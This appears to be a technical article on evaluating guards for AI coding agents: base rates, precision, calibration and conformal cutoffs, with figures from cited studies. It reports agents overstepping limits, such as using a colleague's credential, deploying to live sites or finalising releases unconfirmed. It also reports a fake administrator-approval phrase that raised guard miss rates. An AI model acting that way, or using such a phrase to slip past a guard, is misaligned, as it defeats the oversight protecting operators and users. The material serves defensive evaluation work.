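|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

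The number of false blocks hardly changes, because nearly all the actions are harmless in every row. The number of correct blocks falls in proportion to the base rate, so precision falls too. A better catch rate would help little. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, catching every harmful action would raise precision only from 17% to 20%, while halving the false-block rate would raise it to 29%.

A guard with low precision can still be worth using. If a false block costs $2 and a correct block averts a $200 loss, the guard in the last row averts about $1,660 of losses at a cost of about $800 in false blocks. It breaks even at a base rate of about 1 in 21,000, and below that it costs more than it saves. The operator therefore only needs to estimate the base rate well enough to tell whether it is above or below the break-even point.

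### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to ignore how rare a condition is when they judge what a positive test means, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, and so do 9,999 of the healthy people. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

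Axelsson applied this to software that watches computer logs for intruders. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so that 2 in every 100,000 records came from an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Catching fewer intrusions would matter much less. A detector that caught only 70% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, would still have 58% real alarms. Several of the detectors whose test results he reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his target of 1 in 100,000.

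Axelsson assumed his base rate because he had no good measurements, but his arithmetic also applies to a guard. His target for false alarms is harder to apply because he set it for a site with one security officer, who had to investigate every alarm and would soon stop trusting a detector that was usually wrong. A blocked agent usually tries another way, so as long as no person has to deal with each block, a guard can be useful at a precision that would make an intrusion detector worthless.

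Doctors often limit screening to people at higher risk, which raises the base rate among those they test. A sandbox can do the same for a guard by letting some actions skip review. In Trębacz and colleagues' example from OpenAI, only 720 of 10,000 actions went to the reviewer. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and every harmful action is reviewed, the base rate among reviewed actions is 1 in 720. With the error rates in the table, precision would rise from 2% to about 22%. It would be about 11% with the 0.9% false-block rate that OpenAI measured on actions sent to the reviewer, which are probably harder to judge than ordinary actions. The gain depends on the sandbox containing any harm from the actions that skip review.

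### Why a denial rate is not a base rate

Companies publish how often their guards deny actions more readily than how often actions are harmful. The two are easy to confuse, but denials include false blocks and leave out missed harms:

denial rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-block rate

In the table above, the guard blocks about 0.48% of actions when 1 in 1,000 is harmful and 0.41% when 1 in 10,000 is. A tenfold difference in the base rate barely changes the denial rate because most blocks are false.

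OpenAI's reviewer denied seven of the 720 requests, or 0.97%. At a false-block rate of 0.9%, it would deny six or seven of 720 harmless requests, so the seven denials are about what one would expect if none of the requests was harmful. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the base rate:

base rate = (denial rate − false-block rate) / (catch rate − false-block rate)

With OpenAI's 90.3% catch rate on overeager actions, this comes to about 0.08% of reviewed requests. But with only seven denials, sampling error alone means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 1.2%. Trębacz and colleagues call the snapshot illustrative and say the proportions depend on the use, environment and sandbox setup. They also say OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few of the rare dangerous cases, so they tested the reviewer's catch rate on synthetic ones.

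The share of sessions with a denial is even harder to interpret. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a denial by auto mode. That figure is compatible with many harmful actions or almost none, because a guard that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would produce at least one false block in about 10% of sessions if it judged just 26 harmless actions in each. Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that the guard is useful and does not slow legitimate tasks, but someone would have to examine a sample of the denials to find out how many were correct.

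### Why flagged sessions do not represent all sessions

Anthropic has also counted harmful actions more directly. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on the company's 0-to-10 severity scale and on a second scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At severity 7 (damage to a live system) or higher, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The auto mode rate was also lower at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

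These are percentages of sessions that a safety pipeline flagged because they looked suspicious. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions the pipeline flagged. If it flagged one manually approved session in 1,000, the 6.3% would amount to about 6 in every 100,000 manually approved sessions, plus any harm in sessions it didn't flag. The figures also appear to count harm that got past the user or the guard, whereas the base rate counts harmful actions that the agent proposed.

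The comparison between the two modes has a similar weakness. Suppose that serious harm occurs in 10 of every 100,000 sessions in both modes, and that the pipeline flags all 10. If it also flags enough harmless sessions to bring the totals to 159 under manual approval and 417 under auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions will be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode is no safer. The flagged sessions alone can't rule this out, although there is no evidence that it happened, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers also favoured auto mode. People who choose auto mode may also give their agents different work.

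### Counts from real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Claude graded the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Users presumably wanted most of these actions, so the figure measures how often actions could cause irreversible harm, not how often they do. If the grading is right, at most 0.8% of the calls did irreversible harm. If one irreversible call in 100 were harmful, the rate of irreversible harm would be 1 in 12,500 calls.

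The random sample makes this a better starting point than a collection of flagged sessions. But the researchers could not see how separate calls combined into longer tasks, or reliably distinguish real use from safety tests. They believe many of the apparent data thefts were tests. An operator auditing their own traffic should remove test sessions first, because a few hundred staged attacks could easily outnumber the real harmful actions.

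Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of its individual responses. This figure covers only one kind of misbehaviour, and only the cases that the monitoring caught.

The most detailed count comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, who analysed 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and to grade the damage. The rate of "harm" depends enormously on what counts:

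| What counts as harm | Episodes | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Anything the developer objected to | 16,118 | About 4 for every 5 sessions |
| Any damage to code or systems | 1,372 | 1 in 15 sessions |
| Damage beyond the code or task itself | About 330 | 1 in 62 sessions |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 11 | 1 in 1,870 sessions |

The roughly 330 episodes in the third row are probably closest to what a guard should stop. They include deploying the wrong page to a live site and committing work to the wrong branch. The second row is mostly broken builds and similar bugs. In most of the 11 hardest cases, an agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by finalising a release without confirmation.

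Evaluating a guard requires a rate of harm per action rather than per session. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which command-line sessions averaged about 59 tool calls. If all 20,574 sessions were that long and each episode involved one harmful action, damage beyond the code would occur about once in 3,700 actions, and damage that was hard to reverse about once in 110,000. If each false block cost $2, the guard in the first table would pay for itself at 1 in 3,700 if the average loss were more than about $36. At 1 in 110,000, the loss would have to exceed about $1,060, which is plausible for damage that is hard to reverse.

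These estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. Sessions in code editors probably had fewer than 59 calls, which would make the true rates higher. Any harm that developers didn't notice or mention would also make them higher. The developers chose to make their logs public, so their projects may differ from a company's private systems. The model's severity grades matched the experts' only 64% of the time, and a few wrong grades could greatly change the estimate for a category with 11 cases.

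### Why test rates are much higher

Rates of misbehaviour are far higher in tests of agents. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had a language model continue it by playing the user and inventing the results of the agent's tool calls. The continuation led the agent into one of three situations. In one, the agent's own password or key failed, but a colleague's working one was in a nearby file. Across three models and the three situations, the agent misbehaved in 1% to 94% of sessions, and the situation affected the rate more than the model did.

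The scenes were realistic, since a judge model could not reliably tell the continuations from the real sessions, but their frequency was not, because the researchers created a temptation in every session. The agents used the colleague's credential in 1% to 6% of sessions. If such an opportunity arose in one real session in 1,000, an agent that took it 3% of the time would do so in 3 of every 100,000 sessions. To turn a test result into a base rate, an operator has to multiply it by how often the situation occurs, which the test doesn't measure.

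The base rate also depends on the software around the model. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports rates of out-of-scope actions on harmless tasks ranging from 0.2% to 27.7%. The rate for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the framework that connected it to its tools. Frameworks with permissive defaults had much higher rates than one that asked before continuing. An operator therefore can't safely use another company's base rate, even if both use the same model.

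### Auditing a random sample

The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to draw actions at random from live traffic and have people label them. The sample has to include actions the guard allowed, since a sample of only blocked actions contains none of the harmful ones it missed. If the operator wants to know what fixed rules miss, the sample should also include actions those rules let through. Labellers should have more information than the guard had, including what happened afterwards and, where possible, what the user says they meant.

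Most samples of a reasonable size will contain few or no harmful actions. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this chance is 5% when np ≈ 3, so the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If 3,000 random actions include no harmful ones, the base rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below the break-even rate of 1 in 21,000 would take about 63,000 random actions with no harmful ones.

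Finding three harmful actions in a sample of 30,000 suggests a rate of 1 in 10,000, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 48,000 to 1 in 3,400. The range is wider if many of the actions come from the same sessions, because one confused agent may issue dozens of harmful commands in a row. Sampling only one action from each of many sessions avoids this clustering, but the operator then has to give more weight to actions from longer sessions.

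The base-rate fallacy applies to the audit too. Suppose a labeller wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 harmless actions as harmful. In a sample of 30,000 actions with three harmful ones, that adds about 30 false positives and makes the rate look 11 times its true value. The remedy is to recheck every action marked as harmful, which takes little work because there are so few. When Tang and colleagues used a language model for this second check, they discarded 46% of the episodes found in the first pass. But rechecking can't recover harmful actions that the labellers missed. If they miss half, the upper limit on the rate after finding none in n actions doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

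### Sampling the risky actions more heavily

Labelling 63,000 actions would waste much effort, since most are file reads and routine edits. It is better to divide the actions into classes and label a larger share of the riskier ones. Suppose a week's 100,000 actions consist of 98,000 routine ones and 2,000 deletions, uploads and deployments. The operator labels 1,000 of the routine actions and finds none harmful, then labels 500 of the risky ones and finds five harmful.

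Five of the 1,500 labelled actions were harmful, or 0.33%, but this overstates the overall rate because risky actions are overrepresented in the sample. To correct this, the operator weights each labelled action by 1 divided by its chance of selection. Each risky action had a one-in-four chance, so it counts as four, and the five harmful ones represent about 20 in the full week. The estimated base rate is then 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%.

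That estimate leaves out a large uncertainty about the routine actions. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of them could be harmful, which would add 294 harmful actions. The separate rates are more useful than the total for the guard's decisions. The prior probability of harm is about 1% for a deletion, upload or deployment and less than 0.3% for a routine action.

Medical researchers use the same weights when a disease is rare. In *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024) tested a breast cancer risk model on samples that included everyone who developed the disease but only some of those who didn't. Without weights, there appeared to be 18.38 times as many cancers as the model predicted. Weighting reduced this ratio to 1.68, almost the same as the 1.69 they found in the full study population. The model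 did underestimate the risk, but leaving out the weights made the ratio about eleven times too high.

Weighting a sample to estimate a base rate works only if the operator knows each action's chance of being selected. Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions, but nobody knows what share of all overeager actions they represent, so they can't be weighted to give a base rate. In general, an operator who has labeled only flagged sessions can fix this problem by also labeling a random sample of unflagged ones.

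### Correcting a score from a different mix

Developers often train guards on sets in which half of the examples are harmful, because a realistic set would contain too few harmful ones to learn from. The guard's scores then reflect a 50% base rate of harm. An operator who knows the true base rate can correct the scores using odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't.

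By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an action is harmful equal the base-rate odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence about that action. The evidence stays the same when the base rate changes, so only the base-rate odds need replacing:

corrected odds = guard's odds × (true base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

Suppose the guard gives an action a 90% probability of harm, which is odds of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. Half the actions in its training set were harmful, so the base-rate odds there were 1. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful in use, the true base-rate odds are 1/999. Multiplying 9 by 1/999 gives corrected odds of 9/999, or a probability of about 0.9%. If a harmful action loses $200 and a false block costs $2, the cutoff is about 1%, so the guard should allow the action despite its 90% score.

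| Guard's score | If 1 in 100 is harmful | If 1 in 1,000 is harmful | If 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

Small differences between high scores become large after correcting for the base rate. If 1 in 1,000 proposed actions is harmful, a score of 99% becomes 9% and a score of 99.9% becomes 50%, so a guard that rounds both to "99%" discards information the operator needs.

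The correction assumes that the guard's scores were accurate for the training mix, and that only the proportion of harmful actions differs in real use. The second assumption often fails. If the harmful training examples were crude, invented attacks, the guard may give a low score to a subtle real one, and multiplying the odds won't fix that. Multiplying the odds won't help either if the harmless examples were easier to recognise than the strange but legitimate commands real users need.

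An operator who has separate base rates for different classes of action should also use the training rate for the same class. Suppose 80% of the deletions in a training set were harmful, compared with half of the examples overall. The guard will have learned to give an action a higher score just for being a deletion. If 1% of real deletions are harmful, the operator should divide the odds for 1% by the odds for 80%. A score of 90% then becomes about 2.2%. Dividing by the odds for the whole training set would give 8.3%, because the fact that the action is a deletion would be counted twice, once in the score and once in the base rate.

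## Getting a probability the cutoff can be applied to

The base-rate correction assumes that the guard's scores were already accurate, but raw scores from language models usually aren't. An operator can still use them after measuring how often harm occurs at each score, though this requires harmful examples, which are scarce.

### Where the number comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, so software can prompt it for a verdict and record the probability of "harmful". Software can also prompt the model to state a risk from 0 to 100. A classifier trained on labelled examples outputs a number directly. Any of these numbers can rank dangerous actions above safe ones but still not match how often actions with a given score are harmful.

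Confidence scores that a model writes out work less well than token probabilities when false alarms have to be rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared the two for detecting unsafe content and false statements. On several datasets, the written scores caught none of the bad cases when false alarms were held to 1%. One likely cause is that models tend to give a few round numbers. If a model gives its highest score to 3% of harmless actions, any cutoff that blocks anything will block at least 3% of harmless actions. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a study of phishing detection, examines how such coarse scores affect calibration.

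A score can also measure the wrong thing. Some guards estimate how much outside content, rather than the user's request, influenced an action, because prompt injections work through outside content. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested this signal on 24 matched cases. In one, a user asks for a transfer to Alice, and the account number comes either from the user or from a legitimate banking tool. The transfer is identical and authorised both times. In all 24 cases, the action scored as more like an attack when a tool supplied the missing detail. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than making the action unauthorised did. Cutoffs that flagged no authorised action caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with one scoring model and 38% with another. Recalibration can't fix such a score, because it changes the probability assigned to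 each score but not how the actions are ranked.

### Ranking well and still being wrong at 1%

The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a guard that guesses and 1 for one that ranks perfectly. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged, so the AUC can't show whether a score of 1% means a 1% risk.

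Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give a medical example of the difference between ranking cases well and estimating their probabilities accurately. Two models that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke had almost the same AUC, 0.771 and 0.776, in a study of 2 million British patients. Doctors traditionally considered a 20% risk high. At that threshold, the first model, which was well calibrated, would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The second would have selected 206 despite its slightly higher AUC, because its risk estimates were too high.

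Calibration on average compares the mean score with the overall share of harmful actions. If a guard's scores average 2% and 0.5% of the actions are harmful, the scores are too high overall. The calibration slope measures whether the scores are spread too widely or too narrowly. A slope below 1 means that the high scores are too high and the low ones too low. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with this problem, which gives some patients a near-100% risk when 75% of them have the outcome, and others a near-0% risk when 25% do. A slope above 1 means that the scores are too close together.

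A guard mainly needs calibration near the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1%, it blocks an action scored at 20% whether the true risk is 20% or 14%, so that error changes nothing. Confusing 0.5% with 2% does change the decision. In this invented example, a guard has scored 10,000 actions:

| Guard's score | Actions | Harmful actions the scores imply | Actual harmful actions | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
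| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 | 16 | 2% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 28 | 14% |
| All | 10,000 | 53 | 53 | 0.53% |

The guard's average predicted risk is exactly right, and it ranks the three groups correctly. But with a 1% cutoff, it allows the 800 actions in the middle group, whose true risk is 2%. If a harmful action costs $200 and a false block costs $2, blocking that group would have prevented $3,200 in losses at a cost of $1,568 in false blocks.

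Expected calibration error, a common summary figure, would hide the problem. It is the average gap between predicted and observed frequency across bins of predictions, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. In the example it is only 0.24 percentage points, because nine-tenths of the actions are in the first group. A guard that scored every action zero would have an error of only 0.53 points. When harm is rare, the operator should look at the observed rate of harm among actions scored near the cutoff.

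### Recalibrating the score

Recalibration takes a set of actions with known outcomes and fits a rule that converts the guard's scores into observed frequencies. The logistic method, also called Platt scaling, fits two numbers, α and β:

log-odds of harm = α + β × log-odds of the guard's score

*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* uses the same equation to check clinical models. If the scores are already accurate, α is 0 and β is 1. A β below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and α then shifts all scores up or down. If the fit gives α = −2 and β = 0.5, for example, a raw score of 99% becomes 57%, 10% becomes 4.3%, 1% becomes 1.3% and 0.1% becomes 0.4%. To block actions with a true risk of 1% or more, this guard would have to block raw scores of about 0.55% or more.

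Temperature scaling is a simpler version that fixes α at 0 and divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose models as content moderators and found all of them substantially overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. A raw score of 99.9% would become 93% at the lowest of these temperatures and 68% at the highest. Scaling cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It didn't change the rates of false alarms and misses, because the cutoff was 50% and scaling never moves a score across 50%. Scaling can change verdicts when a guard uses a 1% cutoff. At a temperature of 2.7, a raw score of 0.1% becomes about 7%, which turns an approval into a block.

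The isotonic method assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled actions by score and merges neighbouring groups until the observed rate of harm never falls from one group to the next. If three successive groups of 500 actions contain 1, 3 and 2 harmful actions, the last two groups are out of order, so the method merges them into a group of 1,000 with 5 harmful actions and converts every score in that range to 0.5%. The resulting step function can follow any rising curve, whereas the logistic method can fit only one family of curves.

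That flexibility requires more data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without for a full calibration curve. Anthropic's test set had 52 real overeager actions. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, a random sample would need about 200,000 actions to include 200 harmful ones.

The shortage is worst at the low end, where the cutoff is. Suppose an operator labels 1,000 actions with scores near 1% and finds ten harmful. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%, so with a 1% cutoff, the operator can't tell whether the guard should block these actions. The two methods also fail in different ways when low-scoring harmful examples are missing. If none of the 500 lowest-scoring actions proved harmful, isotonic calibration sets their risk to zero, and the guard will allow such actions however large the possible loss. By the rule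 of three, their risk could be as high as 0.6%. Logistic calibration avoids zeros by extending a line fitted mostly to higher scores, but the true risk may not follow that line at low scores.

With a few dozen harmful examples, it seems best to fit only α and β, and to label more actions that score near the cutoff. The operator then has to use the sampling weights from the previous section in the fit. If the harmful examples come from a separate test set, the operator also has to correct the result for the real base rate.

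The base-rate correction can't replace recalibration. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing blocked coronary arteries, developed on patients of whom 31% had the disease and then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The model's estimates in Innsbruck were too high and too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. Correcting the odds for the higher base rate would have raised every estimate further. Refitting the model to local patients improved its calibration.

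### Guards whose scores leave nothing to tune

Recalibration depends on the guard giving different scores to actions with different risks. Some guards that reason before answering barely vary their scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares a guard that writes out its reasoning with ResponseGuard, which produces a score in one pass without writing anything. Both screen the text and images in AI conversations for harmful content, so they are not action guards.

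Almost all (99.8%) of the reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one. This is probably because the written reasoning states the answer before the model gives its verdict, so the verdict token is nearly certain even in difficult cases. When Na limited false alarms to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its catch rate. Running the guard several times and counting the votes would add little, because fresh reasoning about the same text changed the verdict only 2.5% of the time.

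ResponseGuard had a calibration error of 4.3%, which fell to 1.5% after temperature scaling. It was slightly better than the reasoning guard at identifying harmful responses but worse at identifying harmful requests, mainly those with images. It took 68 milliseconds per verdict, compared with 10 seconds for the reasoning guard. Na tested only one family of reasoning guards, and the two designs used different underlying models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The average error of 1.5 percentage points is larger than a 1% cutoff, so it does not establish that ResponseGuard would be accurate at that cutoff.

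In a two-stage guard like auto mode, the quick first stage is therefore the more promising source of a score. An operator with access to the model's token probabilities could record the probability the model assigned to its answer and recalibrate it. However, that stage's instruction to err on the side of blocking complicates this, because instructions about how bad errors are can distort a model's estimate of risk.

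### What happens when the model knows the costs

When an error becomes more or less serious, the cutoff should change but the probability should not, because the action and the evidence about it are the same. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep the two separate when they review code.

The researchers took 360 problems reported in Python projects and selected two AI-written patches for each, one that had passed the project's tests and one that had failed them. Four models reviewed the patches: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5, which ran in Codex. In the main comparison, each model saw the patch, the surrounding code and a "warning" or "clear" card from a separate monitor model. The reviewing model then gave a probability that the patch would fail and decided whether to accept or reject it.

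Each model reviewed 400 patches twice, with prompts that differed by only a few lines. In one version, accepting a bad patch was as harmful as rejecting a good one, and the prompt gave the matching cutoff of 50%. In the other, accepting a bad patch was ten times as harmful, and the cutoff given was 1/11, or about 9.1%. The stated probability of failure changed between versions by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

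Much of that movement would have happened anyway, because the models also gave different answers to identical prompts. The researchers measured this on a smaller set of 40 cases per model:

| Reviewer | Shift between the two prompts, 400 pairs | Shift between the two prompts, 40 cases | Shift between identical prompts, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.8 points | 17.4 points | 15.4 points |
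| Grok | 13.6 points | 9.0 points | 5.2 points |
| Mistral | 16.9 points | 11.4 points | 4.6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.3 points | 15.4 points | 10.5 points |

For Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5, changing the prompt added 3.8 to 6.8 points to the variation between identical prompts. DeepSeek's increase of 2 points could be due to chance. The variation between identical prompts is also a problem, because a single answer that can move by 5 to 15 points is poorly suited to a cutoff of 1%. Most of these patches were hard to judge, though, and answers about obviously safe commands may be steadier. Averaging several answers would reduce the noise but require more computation.

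In a controlled set of cases, DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.5 gave lower failure probabilities on average when a wrong approval cost more, while Grok's average hardly changed, so the costs did not simply make the models more cautious. Mistral sometimes gave the cutoff itself as its estimate. When the monitor's card was clear, Mistral answered exactly 9.1% in 37 of the 80 cases where the prompt contained that figure, and in none of the 80 matching cases where it didn't. The experiment can't establish whether Mistral copied the number or first decided to reject and then picked a probability to fit.

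The decisions were poor. Each problem had one good patch and one bad one, so rejecting both cost 1 and accepting both cost 10. The researchers compared three ways of deciding when a wrong approval cost ten times as much:

| Reviewer | Model's own decision | 9.1% cutoff in code, probability from the 10:1 prompt | 9.1% cutoff in code, probability from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
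| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four models did worse than a program that rejects every patch. Misapplying the cutoff explains little of this, since three of the models followed the stated cutoff in 88% to 98% of cases. Applying the cutoff in code helped only slightly when the probabilities came from the 10:1 prompt. Taking the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt reduced the loss for every model, but only by rejecting almost every patch. At most 2.25% of patches were accepted, and none of the four models did better than rejecting them all.

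Kudum and colleagues propose separating the probability estimate from the decision. The reviewer sees only the problem, the patch and the code, and estimates the probability of failure without knowing the costs. A program then recalibrates that estimate with the logistic method, combines it with the monitor's score and applies the cutoff. With equal costs, this system accepted 58% to 68% of the patches at a loss of 0.69 to 0.85, which was better than rejecting them all. Most of the gain for the three weaker reviewers came from the monitor, which was more accurate alone than they were. A second test also supported doing the arithmetic in code. The researchers told the models how reliable a warning card was, and probabilities calculated by Bayes' theorem were more accurate than the models' own revised probabilities in 11 of 12 comparisons.

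At 10:1, the separated system accepted no patches because its evidence was weak. A reviewer that assigns 50% to every patch in this half-good, half-bad set gets a Brier score of 0.25 (the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome). The recalibrated reviewers scored between 0.222 and 0.250. Good recalibration pulls weak scores towards the base rate, here 50%, so no patch's estimated probability of being bad fell below the 9.1% cutoff.

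The same weakness would have the opposite result for a guard. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, the probability starts at 0.1%, and the evidence has to multiply the odds of harm about tenfold to reach a 1% cutoff. A guard with weak evidence would never reach that cutoff, so after recalibration it would allow everything. That would be the right response to its scores, but also a sign that the operator needs a better guard rather than a different cutoff.

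The study is limited as evidence about guards because it concerns code review and its passing and failing patches are equally common. Its prompts also changed the costs and the printed cutoff together, so it can't show which of them moved the estimates. But an operator can easily repeat the test by scoring the same actions with and without the cost instructions, then comparing the difference with the variation between repeated identical calls. Keeping costs out of the prompt also lets the operator use one stored probability with several cutoffs, such as one for a developer at the keyboard and another for an overnight run.

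### Taking the worst plausible estimate

Even a well-calibrated probability can be wrong about an unusual action, and recalibrating on past cases helps little when none of them resembles the new one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a bound for such cases. It assumes that several theories of the world fit the evidence and that one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions could underestimate the risk if the correct theory predicts more harm than the others. If the guard instead uses the highest probability of harm that any of the theories gives, it can't underestimate the true risk.

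Since some wild theory will predict disaster from almost any action, the method first discards the implausible ones. It ranks the theories by their probability given the data, and then applies a setting, α, between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the α in the recalibration formula):

keep a theory if its probability ≥ α × the total probability of that theory and all likelier ones

estimated risk = the highest probability of harm under any theory kept

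Suppose that an agent wants to delete a database table, and the guard considers three theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| The table is a scratch copy | 70% | 0.1% |
| A nightly report uses it | 25% | 2% |
| It holds live customer records | 5% | 60% |

The ordinary average risk is 0.07% + 0.5% + 3%, or about 3.6%. With α at 0.04, all three theories stay and the estimated risk is 60%. With α at 0.1, the third theory drops out because its 5% probability is less than a tenth of the total, and the estimate falls to 2%, below the ordinary average. Setting α too high can therefore make a method meant to be cautious less cautious than ordinary averaging.

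The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate never falls below the true risk if α is less than δ times the true theory's probability before any data. If the true theory started at 5% and the operator wants 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0005. The proof also requires the true theory to be on the list. A simpler version multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then selects the theory with the highest product. It works once there is enough data, but only if the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which an agent's actions rarely are. The theorem also doesn't establish how much data is enough.

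The researchers tested the bound on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Each of the ten options had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features raised the payoff. A payoff above a set level made the bandit explode and ended the episode, so the options with the highest payoffs were also the most dangerous. They compared the cautious bound with the ordinary average and with a guard that knew the true list, over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices each.

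When α was near zero, the cautious guard rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. The guard rarely rejected anything when α was near one, and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like the ordinary average, sometimes with more deaths and lower rewards and sometimes with fewer deaths and higher rewards. The simpler version was about as conservative as the low-α guard. For the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence, α must be below about 1 in 20,000, because there are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. The proof therefore covers only settings at which the guard blocks nearly everything.

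Bengio and colleagues list over-caution among the open problems, along with the difficulty of computing the probabilities of theories about a system as complicated as a real computer system. A learned estimator would also make mistakes, which an agent might learn to exploit. An operator could approximate the idea today by having a guard list several interpretations of a situation and estimate the harm under each, but the proof would not apply to a list generated by a language model.

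The bound also doesn't suit the ordinary cutoff, C / (C + L). That cutoff assumes an average probability and already accounts for the severity of a missed harm, so comparing a worst-case probability with it applies caution twice. In the table example, the average of 3.6% is enough to justify a block at a 1% cutoff. The bound makes more sense with a cap on catastrophic risk, where the operator has already accepted many false blocks and mainly fears that an average will hide one disastrous possibility.

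### Choosing the cutoff from labelled harmful actions

Conformal calibration is a practical way to meet a maximum miss rate without a true probability. It uses a set of known harmful actions to choose a cutoff on the raw score. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies it to guards for AI agents.

Suppose the target miss rate is δ and the operator has n labelled harmful actions. The guard scores each action, the operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1) × δ, rounded down. With 99 harmful actions and a 5% target, the position is 100 × 0.05 = 5, so the guard blocks anything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest. If the next harmful action is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The guard misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest five places, which has a 5% chance.

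This argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds even if they are badly calibrated. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which uses the method to decide when a simpler model can handle an input, confirmed this in an experiment. Recalibration cut the average calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed the share of inputs sent to the simpler model by at most 2.5 percentage points. However, overconfident scores push the cutoff towards an extreme, where chance differences in the calibration set affect it more.

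The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that future harmful actions resemble the labelled ones closely enough that their order carries no information. A set of invented attacks does not meet this assumption if the real danger is an overeager agent, and no fixed set meets it once attackers adapt. Ray added a 16-token phrase claiming an administrator's approval to the text that the guard models judged. At a fixed cutoff, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models. Blocking can also change what an agent tries next, which makes later actions differ from the labelled ones.

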